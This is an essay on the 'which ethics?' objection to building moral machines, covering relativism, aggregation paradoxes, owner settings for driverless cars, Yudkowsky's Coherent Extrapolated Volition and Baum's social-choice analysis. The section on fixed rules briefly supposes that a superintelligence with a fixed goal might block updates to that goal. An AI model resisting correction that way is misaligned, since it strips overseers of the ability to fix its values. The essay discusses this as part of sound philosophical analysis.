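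Some critics thought the objection was enough to end the project. According to *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018), Ryan Tonkens argued that universal agreement on an ethical theory is impossible, so there is no point in trying to program one. That standard is too high, because doctors and judges have never agreed on a theory either, and people still let them make decisions. The objection is more persuasive when limited to cases where people disagree about what the machine should do.

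### Three different complaints

The argument combines three complaints, and an answer to one may leave the others untouched.

- The relativist complaint is that morality depends on the society or the individual, so no view is correct for everyone.
- The disagreement complaint is that there may be a correct view, but even experts cannot agree on what it is.
- The legitimacy complaint is that knowing the correct view would not entitle anyone to impose it.

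In the case of the patient whose religion forbids the antibiotic, a relativist might say that refusing it is right by her community's standards and wrong by her doctor's, and that there is nothing more to find out. Someone worried about disagreement would point out that ethicists may differ over whether the health worker should try again. The patient might object only that nobody consulted her.

Even if every ethicist agreed that the health worker should try again, the patient could still ask what gives ethicists a say in her treatment. Conversely, an elected parliament could pass a law on how often staff may raise a refused treatment, which would give the rule some legitimacy even while ethicists still disagreed about it.

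### Can a relativist condemn slavery?

The Andersons gave the most direct early answer. They began with relativism, and reported that most ethicists reject it, whether it makes morality relative to societies or to individuals. A relativist cannot criticise a society for something its majority approves of, or a person for acting on their own beliefs, however terrible the result. The Andersons thought that torturing a baby and keeping slaves were absolutely wrong, even where people approved. Some people defend relativism as more tolerant, but they repeated a standard reply that a relativist cannot call anything absolutely good, including tolerance.

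The point about tolerance weakens the objection more than the Andersons claimed. "You should not impose your morality on other people" is itself a moral demand, and those who make it against machine ethics expect every programmer to obey it. If morality were relative to a society, programmers from a society that approved of imposing its values would do nothing wrong by imposing them. Relativism therefore gives the objection very little support, although people often base the objection on it.

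The argument from atrocities is less conclusive. A relativist can still condemn slavery by the standards of her own society. She only has to give up the claim that the slaveholders' standards were mistaken by some measure independent of any society. Many people find that unacceptable, but that does not prove relativism false.

Relativism is also not the only alternative to moral truth. As van Wynsberghe and Robbins pointed out, error theorists hold that there are no moral truths, while moral sceptics hold that there are some but people cannot know them. In 2025 LaCroix and Luccioni added emotivism, the view that moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false. An emotivist can condemn slavery as strongly as anyone, so the example of slavery gives her no reason to give up emotivism.

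Even if the slavery example succeeds, it shows only that some moral questions have answers. The wrongness of slavery will rarely matter to a machine that reminds people to take their tablets, and nobody can work out from it whether the machine should call the doctor about a missed dose.

### Who decides what is only a custom?

The Andersons agreed with relativists that societies have different customs. They proposed respecting customs that raise no ethical concern, but not tolerating unethical practices.

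This works well for a robot that has to bow in one country and shake hands in another. It is harder to apply when a family expects to hear a diagnosis before the patient does. One designer might regard that as a custom and have the machine follow it, while another might regard it as a violation of the patient's autonomy and have the machine refuse. Designers can't classify the practice without a view about what patients are owed, which is part of what people disagree about.

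In an interview that Anderson and colleagues published in 2021, Susan Leigh Anderson made the boundary still harder to use. She said that she and Michael Anderson did not believe a machine could interact with people in a situation with no ethically relevant features. In their view, some actions are always better than others, so a machine should apply its ethical principle to everything it does, however trivial. This is sensible, since even a greeting can humiliate someone, but it means that almost nothing counts as "mere custom".

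The two positions can be reconciled if customs count as facts about how to fulfil a duty. A duty to show respect might require a bow in one place and a handshake in another, even though people in both places agree on the duty. Many apparent differences between cultures may be like this. But the family that wants to hear the diagnosis first may believe it is owed the news, in which case the disagreement is about the duty itself.

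### Do unresolved disputes have answers?

The Andersons also accepted that ethicists cannot currently agree on some issues, such as abortion. They denied that this makes every view equally correct. They are right, because doctors often disagree about a treatment and nobody concludes that all treatments work equally well. According to the Andersons, most ethicists believe they should strive for a single correct position. Ethicists might reach it by showing that one position follows from principles they all accept or fits better with their other shared beliefs.

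This is optimistic, because people can agree about everything that matters in a case and still reach different verdicts. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) gives the example of a program that has to decide whether to censor a post containing a famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack. Each feature of the post can count for an action (+), count against it (−) or be neutral (0).

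| Feature | Censor the post | Leave it up |
|---|---|---|
| It shows a naked child | + | − |
| The photograph is in the public domain | 0 | + |
| It is a historical document | − | + |

If an action needs at least two features in its favour, only leaving the post up is permissible. If a single feature against an action is enough to forbid it, neither action is permissible. If one feature in favour is enough, both actions are permissible. People who accept every entry in the table could defend any of these rules, and they cannot tell from the entries alone which rule is right.

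The same difficulty arises in medicine. In the Anderson and colleagues interview, Susan Leigh Anderson said that medical ethicists agree on using Beauchamp and Childress's principles to frame their discussions. But agreeing on the principles does not settle how much weight each should have, which is why the Andersons collected verdicts on particular cases.

The Andersons had also suggested why there should be more agreement about ethics in medicine than in business or law. A doctor aims for the patient's best possible health, which is ethically defensible, whereas a company may aim to make as much money as it can and a lawyer may serve a guilty client. This explanation is plausible for most of medicine, but a patient who refuses treatment has often decided that something matters more to her than the best possible health. The Andersons had therefore started with a dilemma in which the shared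 goal helps least.

### What should the machine do in the meantime?

The Andersons concluded that ethics in a machine "can't be more complete than is accepted ethical theory", so designers should build in what ethicists accept and update the machine as ethicists settle more issues. They cared more about the theory being consistent than about it being complete, and they hoped that machines would help ethicists by exposing contradictions in their theories.

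Being able to update the machine is an advantage over fixed laws like Asimov's. Consistency is a weaker safeguard, because a machine could be consistent by pressing every patient who refused treatment or by pressing none. The plan also requires somebody to declare that a dispute is over, and the Andersons did not say who.

The more serious difficulty is that a machine already at the bedside has to act before ethicists agree. The Andersons hoped that the behaviour of machines would not fall into too many of the disputed areas. But if ethicists disagree about whether EthEl should report a missed dose, EthEl will still either call the doctor or stay silent. Staying silent is not neutral, because it is what the people who oppose reporting wanted.

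In the Anderson and colleagues interview, the interviewers asked Michael Anderson whether a machine might go back and forth forever between two duties. He replied that if the duties are nearly equal, the machine can choose either when time is up. He recalled that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had told Susan that "ethics is what you do when you run out of time."

Choosing at random is a good way to break a tie, but a dispute among ethicists is usually not a tie. Half of them may think that trying again would seriously wrong the patient, and the other half that giving up would abandon her. A random choice would treat the two options as equally good, which hardly any of them believe.

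A machine could instead hand the decision to a person. Allen and colleagues asked whether an autonomous agent should pass responsibility to its human controllers whenever every option might cause harm, and whether it would then be autonomous enough to be useful. In the medicine case, both accepting the refusal and trying again might cause harm, so a machine following this rule would hand over every difficult refusal, probably to the health worker whose recommendation the patient had just rejected.

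A third possibility is to give each moral view a probability of being right and combine them. Baum and Slavkovik set out a formula of this kind. When the facts are certain, it reduces to:

Expected moral value of an action = the sum, over all the moral views, of the probability that the view is right × the score that the view gives the action

Suppose a machine considers only two views, one about the patient's health and the other about her freedom to choose. These scores, out of 10, are invented.

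| Action | Health view | Choice view |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 2 | 9 |
| Try again | 6 | 4 |

If p is the probability that the health view is right, accepting the refusal scores 2p + 9(1 − p), or 9 − 7p. Trying again scores 6p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 2p. The two scores are equal when p is 5/9, about 56 per cent. At 50 per cent the machine accepts the refusal, by 5.5 to 5, and at 60 per cent it tries again, by 5.2 to 4.8.

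Somebody must therefore supply p, and a poll of ethicists would not give it directly, because the share who hold a view is not the probability that it is true. The scores also have to be comparable. If supporters of the health view had used a scale twice as long, their scores would be 4 and 12, and at 50 per cent the machine would try again, because that option would score 8 against 6.5. This method makes the uncertainty visible, which is better than hiding it, but the designers still have to choose between the views.

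### Does agreement give ethicists authority?

The Andersons' plan depends on enough ethical agreement to build into a machine, but there is little agreement on moral theory. Baum and Slavkovik wrote that no moral theory has "achieved sufficient consensus" to serve as a foundation for machines, and LaCroix and Luccioni wrote that whether ethics has any objective truths is highly contentious, even among experts.

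LaCroix and Luccioni illustrated the disagreement between theories with two thought experiments. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first, a bystander can pull a switch to send it towards one person instead. In the second, the only way to stop it is to push someone off a footbridge into its path. A utilitarian would usually act in both cases, because one death is better than five. A Kantian would at least refuse to push, because pushing uses a person merely as a means. In experiments, most people say they would pull the switch but not push.

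However, philosophers designed these cases to make the theories disagree. LaCroix and Luccioni also noted that different theories often prescribe the same action for different reasons. This helps the Andersons, who needed ethicists to agree only about cases, not about theories. The few ethicists who tested GenEth mostly did agree about cases.

Agreement is better evidence when people reach it independently. If medical ethicists all learned from the same textbook, their agreement will partly reflect what the textbook includes.

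Ethicists may still have expertise that is useful to designers. Susan Leigh Anderson gave an example from the pandemic in the interview with Anderson and colleagues. Someone who recorded only whether people had been offered a vaccine might notice that fewer members of minority communities took it. An ethicist would be more likely to ask whether those communities had good historical reasons for distrust, or whether the offer had gone out over the internet to people who could not use it. This example strongly supports having ethicists check which facts a machine records, but gives less support to having them decide how much a patient's freedom is worth compared with her health.

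Expertise does not answer the legitimacy complaint either. If all structural engineers agree that a bridge will hold, a town has excellent reason to believe them, but their agreement does not give them the right to decide whether the town builds it.

The strongest part of the Andersons' answer was their insistence that a machine should be able to cite the principle behind its decision. A patient who learns that the machine tried again because it judged her refusal to be less than fully autonomous can dispute that specific judgment. This is valuable, but being told the reason for a decision does not give her a say in it.

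They also argued that society might be unable to stop some researchers from developing autonomous machines, and that it should fear machines without an ethical component more than machines with one. If this is correct, it justifies building in some ethics, but it gives no reason to prefer the ethicists' version to one that patients or legislators had approved.

Susan Leigh Anderson's later proposal to let the majority decide what driverless cars should do partly answers the legitimacy complaint. She thought humans would still make the life-and-death decisions, because they would give the cars their rules and be accountable for the results. But she hoped mainly to win acceptance for the cars, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguished what people accept from what is acceptable. Many people accept an app that tracks their location, for instance, but that does not make the tracking acceptable.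 A public vote could make a policy more legitimate if it gave people real control, but less so if its organisers had already decided that the cars were coming.

### Allen, Wallach and Smit leave the question open

Wallach (2007) asked whose morality to implement, but he, Allen and Smit did not argue that ethicists should choose. Wallach thought the need for moral machines was already becoming urgent. His example was the Asian financial crisis of 1997, which he believed automated trading had made worse. If machines are already doing damage, researchers have a reason to begin before philosophers agree.

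Allen and colleagues treated the choice of values as a practical problem that is not unique to software, because theologians, philosophers and social theorists have debated for centuries what should guide human behaviour. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands a solution in advance, since parents bring up children and hospitals train nurses without one. But a nurse's moral opinions affect her own patients and her colleagues can overrule her, while a program might apply the same opinion in a thousand hospitals on the same day.

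They also explained why the usual engineering standards would not settle the matter. A good chess program wins games and a good robotic vacuum cleaner cleans floors, so "good" is defined by what their users want them to do. A robot with many uses has no such measure. If a stranger needs help, somebody has to decide whether the robot should go to him when this would delay its work for its owner.

They therefore aimed only for machines whose behaviour satisfied appropriate norms within the "bounded morality" of predictable situations. This requires much less agreement than the Andersons' plan. A utilitarian and a Kantian may both want a hospital robot to keep medical records private, and an engineer can build that in without deciding which theory is better.

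The modest aim fails when every available action may offend somebody. In the medicine case, trying again may offend the patient, while accepting her refusal may offend her daughter. Allen and colleagues also left the question less open than it first appears, because they wanted artificial moral agents to honour privacy, uphold shared ethical standards, protect civil rights and individual liberty, and further the welfare of others. Most readers would probably accept that list, but liberty and welfare conflict in the medicine case.

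They wanted philosophers, robotic and software engineers, legal theorists, developmental psychologists and other social scientists to help with such problems. This group is wider than the Andersons' group of ethicists and more likely to catch mistakes. A lawyer might notice that a rule about consent is illegal, and a psychologist might notice that frightened people will not understand the machine's question. But the list includes only professionals, and leaves out people who would take part simply because the machine will make decisions about them.

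In their article, Allen and colleagues presented members of the public mainly as people who need reassurance. They described driverless trains, which the London Underground first tested in April 1964. Rail workers feared for their jobs and passengers doubted that the trains were safe, so human drivers kept taking the trains through stations. Planners in Paris said that the remaining problems were "political, not technical". Allen and colleagues expected a good safety record to overcome some of the resistance, but thought most passengers would still want human judgement in certain crises, some of which would involve ethics.

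Calling a problem political does not make it smaller for anyone concerned with legitimacy. Passengers can learn from a safety record that a train rarely crashes, but not whom it should hit if it must hit either five railway workers or a child, which was one of the article's own examples.

However, Allen and colleagues allowed for an answer that the Andersons mostly resisted. If people's ability to develop or manage artificial moral agents proved clearly limited, they wanted researchers to stop relying on autonomous systems and have humans intervene more in the machines' decisions. That may be the most honest response where people cannot settle whose morality to use.

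### Would a merely safe machine avoid the question?

van Wynsberghe and Robbins went further and called for a moratorium on selling robots that their makers claim can reason ethically. They argued that a machine could be morally better than people only if there were some standard of moral truth, and only if people knew what it was. They wanted engineers to describe their products as safe and stop calling them moral.

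Early researchers pointed out that a machine can work in a place where lives are at stake without having a moral role. The Corti system, for example, listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack in the caller's breathing and speech. It reports what it finds to the operator, who remains responsible for the decision.

This is a good model for many machines, and dropping the word "moral" would remove some misleading advertising. But designers would still have to choose values, as two of van Wynsberghe and Robbins's examples suggest. In one, an older person asks a household robot for a fourth glass of wine. They used the case to show how hard it is to say whether fetching the wine would be a misuse of the robot. A designer who wanted only a safe robot would still have to decide whether the fourth glass was a hazard or the owner's own business.

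In the other example, a couple have been drinking at home and the man becomes violent. The woman runs to her car, but a breathalyser detects alcohol and the engine will not start. The breathalyser does no moral reasoning. Its designers decided that stopping drunk drivers mattered more than the rare emergency in which someone needs to escape, and the woman bears the consequences. But with a device this simple, she can find out which rule stopped her more easily than she could with a complicated moral reasoner.

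### Can anyone measure how ethical a machine is?

The objection has returned in recent work on testing AI. Researchers usually compare systems by means of a benchmark, which combines a set of data with a way of scoring performance on it. LaCroix and Luccioni argued that no such benchmark is possible for ethics. In outline, their main argument runs as follows:

1. A benchmark compares a system's answers with the correct ones.
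2. For a benchmark of ethics, the correct answers would have to be moral facts.
3. Philosophers dispute whether there are any moral facts.
4. Anyone who claims to have measured how ethical a system is has therefore assumed something that they are not entitled to assume.

Their main example was the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game in which people choose whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. If a company trained a car on the results and scored it against them, a high score would show only that the car's choices matched the players' choices. The company might still advertise the car as more ethical than its rivals.

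If philosophers disagree about whether moral facts exist, nobody is yet justified in claiming to measure them, but that does not make measuring them "impossible." LaCroix and Luccioni also argued that even if moral facts exist, no dataset can include all of the endless rare situations in the world. Crash tests cannot cover every situation either, but they are still useful because they catch some dangerous cars.

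Their criticism is convincing when applied to how researchers describe their results. For example, the perfect score in the Andersons' 18-case experiment measured agreement with particular ethicists. The Andersons could have reported it that way and lost only the suggestion that the machine had got the ethics right.

LaCroix and Luccioni recommended that researchers talk about values instead of ethics. They thought values were clearly relative to somebody, so anyone who uses the word has to explain which values they mean and whose they are. They added that even if utilitarianism were proved true, a designer would still need to ask whose utility to maximise. Under this proposal, a hospital would advertise its machine as following the hospital's values. Patients would then know whom to challenge, but the hospital would gain no further right to decide for them.

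Researchers in value alignment now try to make systems behave in line with human preferences, often by training them on people's feedback without giving them explicit moral principles. Baum and Slavkovik compared this approach with machine ethics. They thought it appealed partly because people disagree about morality, and combining many people's preferences seems to avoid the need to choose a moral theory. In their view, combining preferences only moves the moral choice, often to a place where it is harder to see. Somebody still has to decide whose preferences count, how to measure them and how to combine them.

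Any of these decisions can settle the medicine case before a machine has learned anything. A hospital might try to let patients choose by training its adviser on the ratings they give when they go home. The adviser would then learn nothing from patients who refused treatment and died in the hospital, whether they had been glad the staff left them alone or had wished somebody had asked again.

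## Can the choice be left to the owner, or to what humanity would want?

Designers who accept the "which ethics?" objection might try to avoid choosing a morality themselves. They could leave the choice to whoever uses the machine, or have the machine work out what people would want if they were better informed and had thought harder. That may differ from what most people say they want now.

### A setting for the owner

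Allen and colleagues raised the possibility of leaving the choice to the owner in 2006. They asked whether a robot should rush to help a stranger when this would delay its work for its owner, and added in parentheses, "Should this be an owner-specified setting?" They left the question unanswered. Owners would probably like such a setting, but an owner who turns the help off risks nothing, and a stranger who has collapsed in the street had no say in it.

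Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University in Ottawa, argued for letting users decide. In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), he described his "tunnel problem". You are alone in a driverless car on a narrow mountain road, and a child trips and falls in front of a tunnel. The car can carry on and kill the child or swerve into the wall and kill you. Millar thought the problem had no correct answer and that for you it was "effectively an end-of-life decision". In medicine such decisions belong to the patient, who may refuse chemotherapy or resuscitation. A designer who decides for every passenger treats them as doctors once treated patients, which Millar called "paternalism by design".

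Millar (2015), in *Technology as Moral Proxy*, argued that a device can act as a person's moral proxy, much as a relative makes decisions for an unconscious patient. He rejected the common view that artefacts are morally neutral. His main example was Jane, a fictional woman with an implanted defibrillator that shocks her heart when its rhythm becomes dangerous. The device will try to resuscitate her unless it is turned off in keeping with a decision not to be resuscitated. If Jane wants it off but cannot turn it off herself, it is acting as a proxy for whoever left it on. Engineers might object to giving patients this control because they could switch the device off by accident or in a moment of confusion. Millar accepted safeguards against accidents, but not ones that block a competent patient's deliberate choice.

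Millar applied the same reasoning to cars. If Google programs a car always to protect its passenger, the car is Google's proxy. He considered this paternalistic even when the passenger would have chosen the same thing, because nobody had asked the passenger. Similarly, a surgeon who operates without asking wrongs even a patient who would have said yes.

### The poll

The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, put the tunnel problem to readers and published the answers in Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014). Ninety-three participants were men and 20 were women, and 43 per cent were aged 25 to 34. Asked who should decide how the car responds, 44 per cent chose the passenger, 33 per cent chose lawmakers and 12 per cent chose manufacturers or designers. Nobody aged 45 or over chose lawmakers. Sixty-four per cent wanted the car to go straight on and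 kill the child, and 36 per cent wanted it to swerve.

Few respondents chose designers, which gives Millar some support, but the passenger did not get a majority. The sample was also small, mostly male and self-selected. Millar helped with the poll, and his article arguing that passengers should decide included an invitation to take it, so some participants had probably just read his case. Everyone was asked to imagine being the passenger. If they had been asked to imagine that their daughter had tripped in front of the tunnel, they might have been less willing to let passengers choose.

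### When somebody else bears the harm

Millar argued that the passenger should decide because the passenger's life is at risk and the manufacturer's is not. This is a good reason to let the passenger decide instead of Google, but it doesn't justify favoring the passenger over the child, whose life is equally at risk and who has no access to the settings. The comparison with medicine fails here because a patient's right to refuse chemotherapy has never included a right to have another patient die in her place.

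The two settings therefore need different justifications. A passenger who sets the car to swerve accepts a risk to himself, and his consent does much to justify it, whereas setting the car to drive on imposes a risk on other people. A legislature might reasonably set a minimum level of protection for pedestrians that every car must meet, and let owners choose to give more. The old woman in one of Millar's examples, who would rather die than kill a child, could then set her car to swerve without anyone else having to agree with her.

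Much more ordinary settings also harm third parties. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute considered a driverless car whose occupants choose how fast it travels. Going faster suits them, but going slower uses less energy and does less damage to the environment. Baum cited a study in which energy use per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on the car's programming. Across all the world's cars, that adds up to an enormous amount of energy, and nobody else has any say in it if cars learn their driving values only from their occupants.

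User settings do not remove the designer's influence either. Millar conceded that a car could not ask its owner about every possible crash, and proposed asking only about choices serious enough to need consent, as doctors do. But whoever decides which choices are serious is making a moral judgement. Millar imagined an animal lover who would rather hit a wall than a deer. If the designers consider deer too trivial to ask about, he cannot set that preference. The designers also choose what the car does when an owner ignores the settings.

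In the medicine case, the harm from a refusal usually falls on the person refusing, so a setting makes sense as long as the patient controls it. She might tell the machine to raise a refused treatment once more and then drop it. But the hospital probably owns the machine, so an "owner-specified setting" would let the hospital decide how hard to press her, which is the kind of arrangement Millar objected to. Even her own setting would not cover every case. If her illness were infectious, her refusal could also affect other patients, and if she became delirious, a health worker would have to judge whether last week's instruction still expressed her wishes.

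### What would people want if they knew more?

Courts in Canada and the United States expect a human proxy to choose what the patient would choose if she could judge soundly. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a similar standard for humanity as a whole. He was asking what should be the goal of a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person and able to reshape the world.

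Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, began with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there. It is actually in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but Yudkowsky said that his volition, in a sense, is for box B. To extrapolate a volition is to work out what somebody would want under better conditions than the present ones. In outline, the machine would do this:

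1. It works out what each person would want if they knew more, as Fred would want box B if he knew where the diamond was.
2. It works out what they would want if they thought faster and better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week's thought.
3. It takes account of the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. The machine leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.
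4. It estimates how people would change if they had grown up further together, since they influence one another.
5. It looks for wishes that these extrapolated people share. This is not a majority vote, because a strong and clear preference among 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak and confused one among 60 per cent.
6. It acts where their wishes agree, and requires more agreement to make something specific happen than to prevent something.
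7. It asks whether people would want this procedure at all, and rewrites itself, replaces itself or shuts down if they would not.

Yudkowsky wanted the machine to be less confident in some extrapolations than in others. He used "spread" for how unpredictable a person's volition is, and "muddle" for how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would reject a banana if she got one and complain if she did not. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. The distance is small if people would accept the result once it was explained, and large if they would find it incomprehensible. The machine should be slow to act on a distant result, although it might still treat it as a warning.

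A patient who refuses a drug because of a false rumour is in much the same position as Fred with his boxes. The case of the patient whose religion forbids the antibiotic is much less clear. If the machine has concluded that her religion is false, "knowing more" would mean losing her faith, as it does in one of Yudkowsky's examples, where Fred eventually discovers that his people's beliefs about celestial beings are a myth. Her extrapolated self would then take the tablets. A believer would say that a better-informed version of her would be more devout, but the machine would have decided that question against her in the first step of the procedure, before anyone counted her wishes.

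Yudkowsky did not recommend that health workers reason in this way. He wrote that people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of interfering for others' own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky thought different precautions applied to a superintelligence. That may be right, since a superintelligence could predict people far better, but a patient might find a very accurate machine that overruled her even more alarming than a meddling doctor.

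### Why not give it rules or a theory?

Some researchers concerned with very capable AI thought that fixed rules and single moral theories were both too dangerous. Yudkowsky complained that people kept proposing a few great moral principles without asking what would happen if those principles were wrong. The Andersons planned to update their machines as ethicists settled more issues. A superintelligence with a fixed goal might not allow such updates, because changing its goal would make it less likely to achieve the current one.

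He also thought that any short list would omit most of what people care about. He illustrated this by writing human values as a sum:

U(x) = U1(x) + U2(x) + U3(x) + … + U245(x)

Each term stands for one human drive, and x is a possible state of the world. The number 245 only illustrates that there are hundreds of drives. If programmers manage to give the machine rough copies of just the first ten, it will pursue those with great skill and ignore the other 235. If safety is on the list and liberty is not, the machine may keep people very safe by confining them to their homes. Yudkowsky did not think that human psychology works like this sum, but the point about omissions does not depend on it.

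His third reason was moral progress. He asked which normal practices of his day would horrify later generations, as segregated buses horrified his own. He also took it for granted that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else".

Others took up the idea. Nick Tarleton presented it in 2010 as a "meta-level" approach to machine ethics, in which designers specify how to find the values rather than the values themselves. Baum reports that Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm observed in 2012 that every moral theory so far faces serious objections, and suggested that a superintelligence might find a better one. They also hoped that extrapolation would remove some of the contradictions in what a person currently wants. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general strategy "indirect normativity".

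Yudkowsky himself had limited confidence in the details. Within two days of writing the essay he declared it "already obsolete", and he left the remark in the published text. He thought he had confused a procedure for asking what people want with a description of a world that would be pleasant to live in. The rules about how much agreement the machine needs before it acts, he now believed, belonged mainly to the description and might make the procedure too hard to change later. He added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports the "obsolete" remark as if he had given up the proposal, though his complaint was narrower than that. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, still presents it as his proposal, but only for an extremely advanced AI whose makers are extremely confident that they can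 give it so complicated a goal.

### Baum's three questions

Baum noticed that this proposal and machines that learn their morality from many people have the same structure as an election, because they all turn individual views into a group decision. He argued that society has no single overall view for a machine to discover, so the result depends on how the designers answer three questions.

The first is standing, or whose views count. Consulting "humankind" could still leave out the roughly one quarter of living people who are under 15, as most elections do. People not yet born may greatly outnumber everyone alive, and their interests could suffer if the machine consults only the present generation. Baum also considered farm animals, which would have reason to object to a robot that learned to manage livestock only from people, and AI systems, which could outvote humanity by copying themselves.

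A person's values can also appear different depending on how they are measured. Baum described an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will speed, but one that learns from her answers to a questionnaire will save energy. He also cited a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future. The annual rates ranged from minus 6 per cent, which makes later benefits worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes them worth nothing. A machine advising on a painful treatment with distant benefits could recommend or reject it depending on which study's method it used.

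Extrapolation was supposed to remove such inconsistencies, but it adds choices about how long people reflect and whether they do it alone or in groups. Baum doubted that reflection always improves people's views. His example was the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after very careful thought that procreation is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. One philosopher is weak evidence of what most people would conclude, and Yudkowsky's requirement of agreement would stop the machine from acting on a view that few others shared. But it would not stop the machine if most people came to agree with Benatar on reflection.

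The last question is how to combine people's views, which is called aggregation. Suppose three people have to choose a hospital's policy on what a machine does after a patient refuses a treatment. It could never mention the treatment again ("stop"), ask one more time ("once") or ask every day ("daily"). The third person thinks that asking once more would annoy patients without changing their minds, so she prefers both "stop" and "daily" to "once".

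| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Stop | Once | Daily |
| Person 2 | Once | Daily | Stop |
| Person 3 | Daily | Stop | Once |

They vote on two policies at a time:

- Stop beats once by two votes to one, because persons 1 and 3 prefer it.
- Once beats daily by two votes to one, because persons 1 and 2 prefer it.
- Daily beats stop by two votes to one, because persons 2 and 3 prefer it.

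The group therefore prefers stop to once, once to daily, and daily to stop. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

A programmer can break the circle by holding two votes in a row, but the policy left out of the first vote always wins the second. If the first vote is between stop and once, for example, stop wins and then loses to daily. A programmer who wanted patients to hear about their refused treatments every day could therefore get that result by choosing the order of the votes, without changing anybody's ranking.

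Counting the strength of preferences, as Yudkowsky suggested, would usually produce a winner, but it would also bring back the utilitarian's problem of comparing one person's feelings with another's. Baum added that many people refuse to trade some of their values at all. If the religious patient gives infinite weight to obeying God and her doctor gives infinite weight to saving life, adding the weights cannot settle the choice, and a programmer who caps both weights misrepresents both people.

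### Could the machine correct its own starting point?

Yudkowsky's essay contains the best reply to Baum, although it predates Baum's objection by many years. Yudkowsky argues that the machine does not need a group view on everything, because it should act only where people's wishes agree. It would find no agreement among the three voters above, so it would leave the matter open. If humanity's wishes as a whole turned out to be too confused to extrapolate, the machine should call a programmer or shut down.

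This works fairly well for a superintelligence deciding whether to transform the world, because people can still change their minds if it leaves the world alone. It works less well on a hospital ward, where doing nothing means never bringing up the treatment again, which is the policy the first person prefers.

In Yudkowsky's proposal, the programmers' answers are also only a starting point. If they choose a bad way of combining views, people's extrapolated wishes would include a wish for a better one, and the machine would adopt it. Yudkowsky thought different starting points might all lead to essentially the same result, in which case the programmers' choices would matter very little. He also allowed that they might lead to different results, each stable once the machine had reached it. Nobody has built such a machine to find out, and Yudkowsky accepted that its initial conditions would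 have a large effect.

Baum's argument therefore shows that designers cannot avoid moral choices, but it does not show that they would do better to pick a theory. He pointed out that a utilitarian machine raises some of the same questions, such as whether to count future generations. Giving every living person an equal say is a moral choice, but it is easier to defend to a stranger than choosing Bentham's theory or Kant's.

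In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Seth Baum (2024) warned that people could influence a machine that follows society's aggregate values by changing those values before the machine measures them. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) distinguished moral aggregation, which combines values and uncertainties in deciding what is right, from social aggregation, which deals with differences between people. The distinction makes it clearer what a designer is combining, but leaves open whose views to include.

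Self-correction is least reliable on that last point. If the programmers begin with living adults, children and animals will gain standing only if those adults, on reflection, want them to have it. Seth Baum compared this to the history of voting in the United States and other countries, where women first got the vote only when enough men voted to give it to them.

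## Which moral traditions and which people were left out?

The question of whose views count also applies to the machines that people actually built. Their builders admitted some moral views and left out others when they chose theories and advisers. Tolmeijer and colleagues recorded which theories the builders chose in a survey published in 2020.

They searched eight databases for the word "implementation" together with terms such as "machine ethics" and "artificial morality", then followed up related work and other papers by the same first authors. They kept a paper only if ethical behaviour was its main focus and it gave enough detail for someone to build the system. They excluded purely theoretical papers, whole books and theses. This left 49 papers on 48 machines, dating from 1994 to 2018.

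Two philosophers and a computer scientist sorted the machines by type of moral theory. The table gives the totals, with a separate column for 2000 to 2015. The table has 50 entries because one paper described two machines, Jeremy and W.D.

| Type of theory | All years | 2000 to 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties or rules | 15 | 9 |
| Consequences | 9 | 6 |
| Particularism | 2 | 1 |
| Virtue ethics alone | 0 | 0 |
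| Two or more types combined | 12 | 7 |
| Left to the user to configure | 4 | 1 |
| Ambiguous | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 50 | 29 |

Six of the seven combined systems from the early period joined duties to consequences. These six and the systems that used only duties or only consequences make up 21 of the 29 early entries. The field was also small enough for one team to matter a good deal, since five of the 29 entries are the Andersons' programs.

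Across all years, 31 entries were top-down, seven were bottom-up and 12 mixed the two approaches, although Tolmeijer and colleagues classified one medical system inconsistently. They also found that 51 per cent of the papers allowed for more than one kind of ethics, but that category is broad. It would include a program that offers its user a choice between Kant and utilitarianism, or one that lets two machines follow different lists of duties. Hardly any system could take account of culture or a society's preferences, and fewer than 17 per cent let the user give feedback.

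We cannot tell from these counts how Western the field was. Tolmeijer and colleagues did not classify papers by the country where their authors worked, and they searched with English terms. Their list omits Rzepka and Araki's Japanese system. They also sorted systems by type of theory, with no separate categories for traditions such as Confucianism or Buddhism, so they put Bringsjord and Taylor's divine-command robot under duties and rules, along with the Andersons' programs.

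### Why was virtue ethics set aside?

The Andersons left out virtue ethics. They cared only about what machines do, not about character, so they thought a theory of right action was all they needed.

Others had practical reasons for leaving out virtue ethics. Tolmeijer and colleagues pointed out that it is unclear whether a machine has a character, and that nobody can recognise a virtue from actions alone because the reasons behind them matter. Someone would also have to choose a role model for the machine and decide which virtues matter most. One writer they cited held that every virtue has a matching principle. If so, a programmer loses little by writing down the principle instead.

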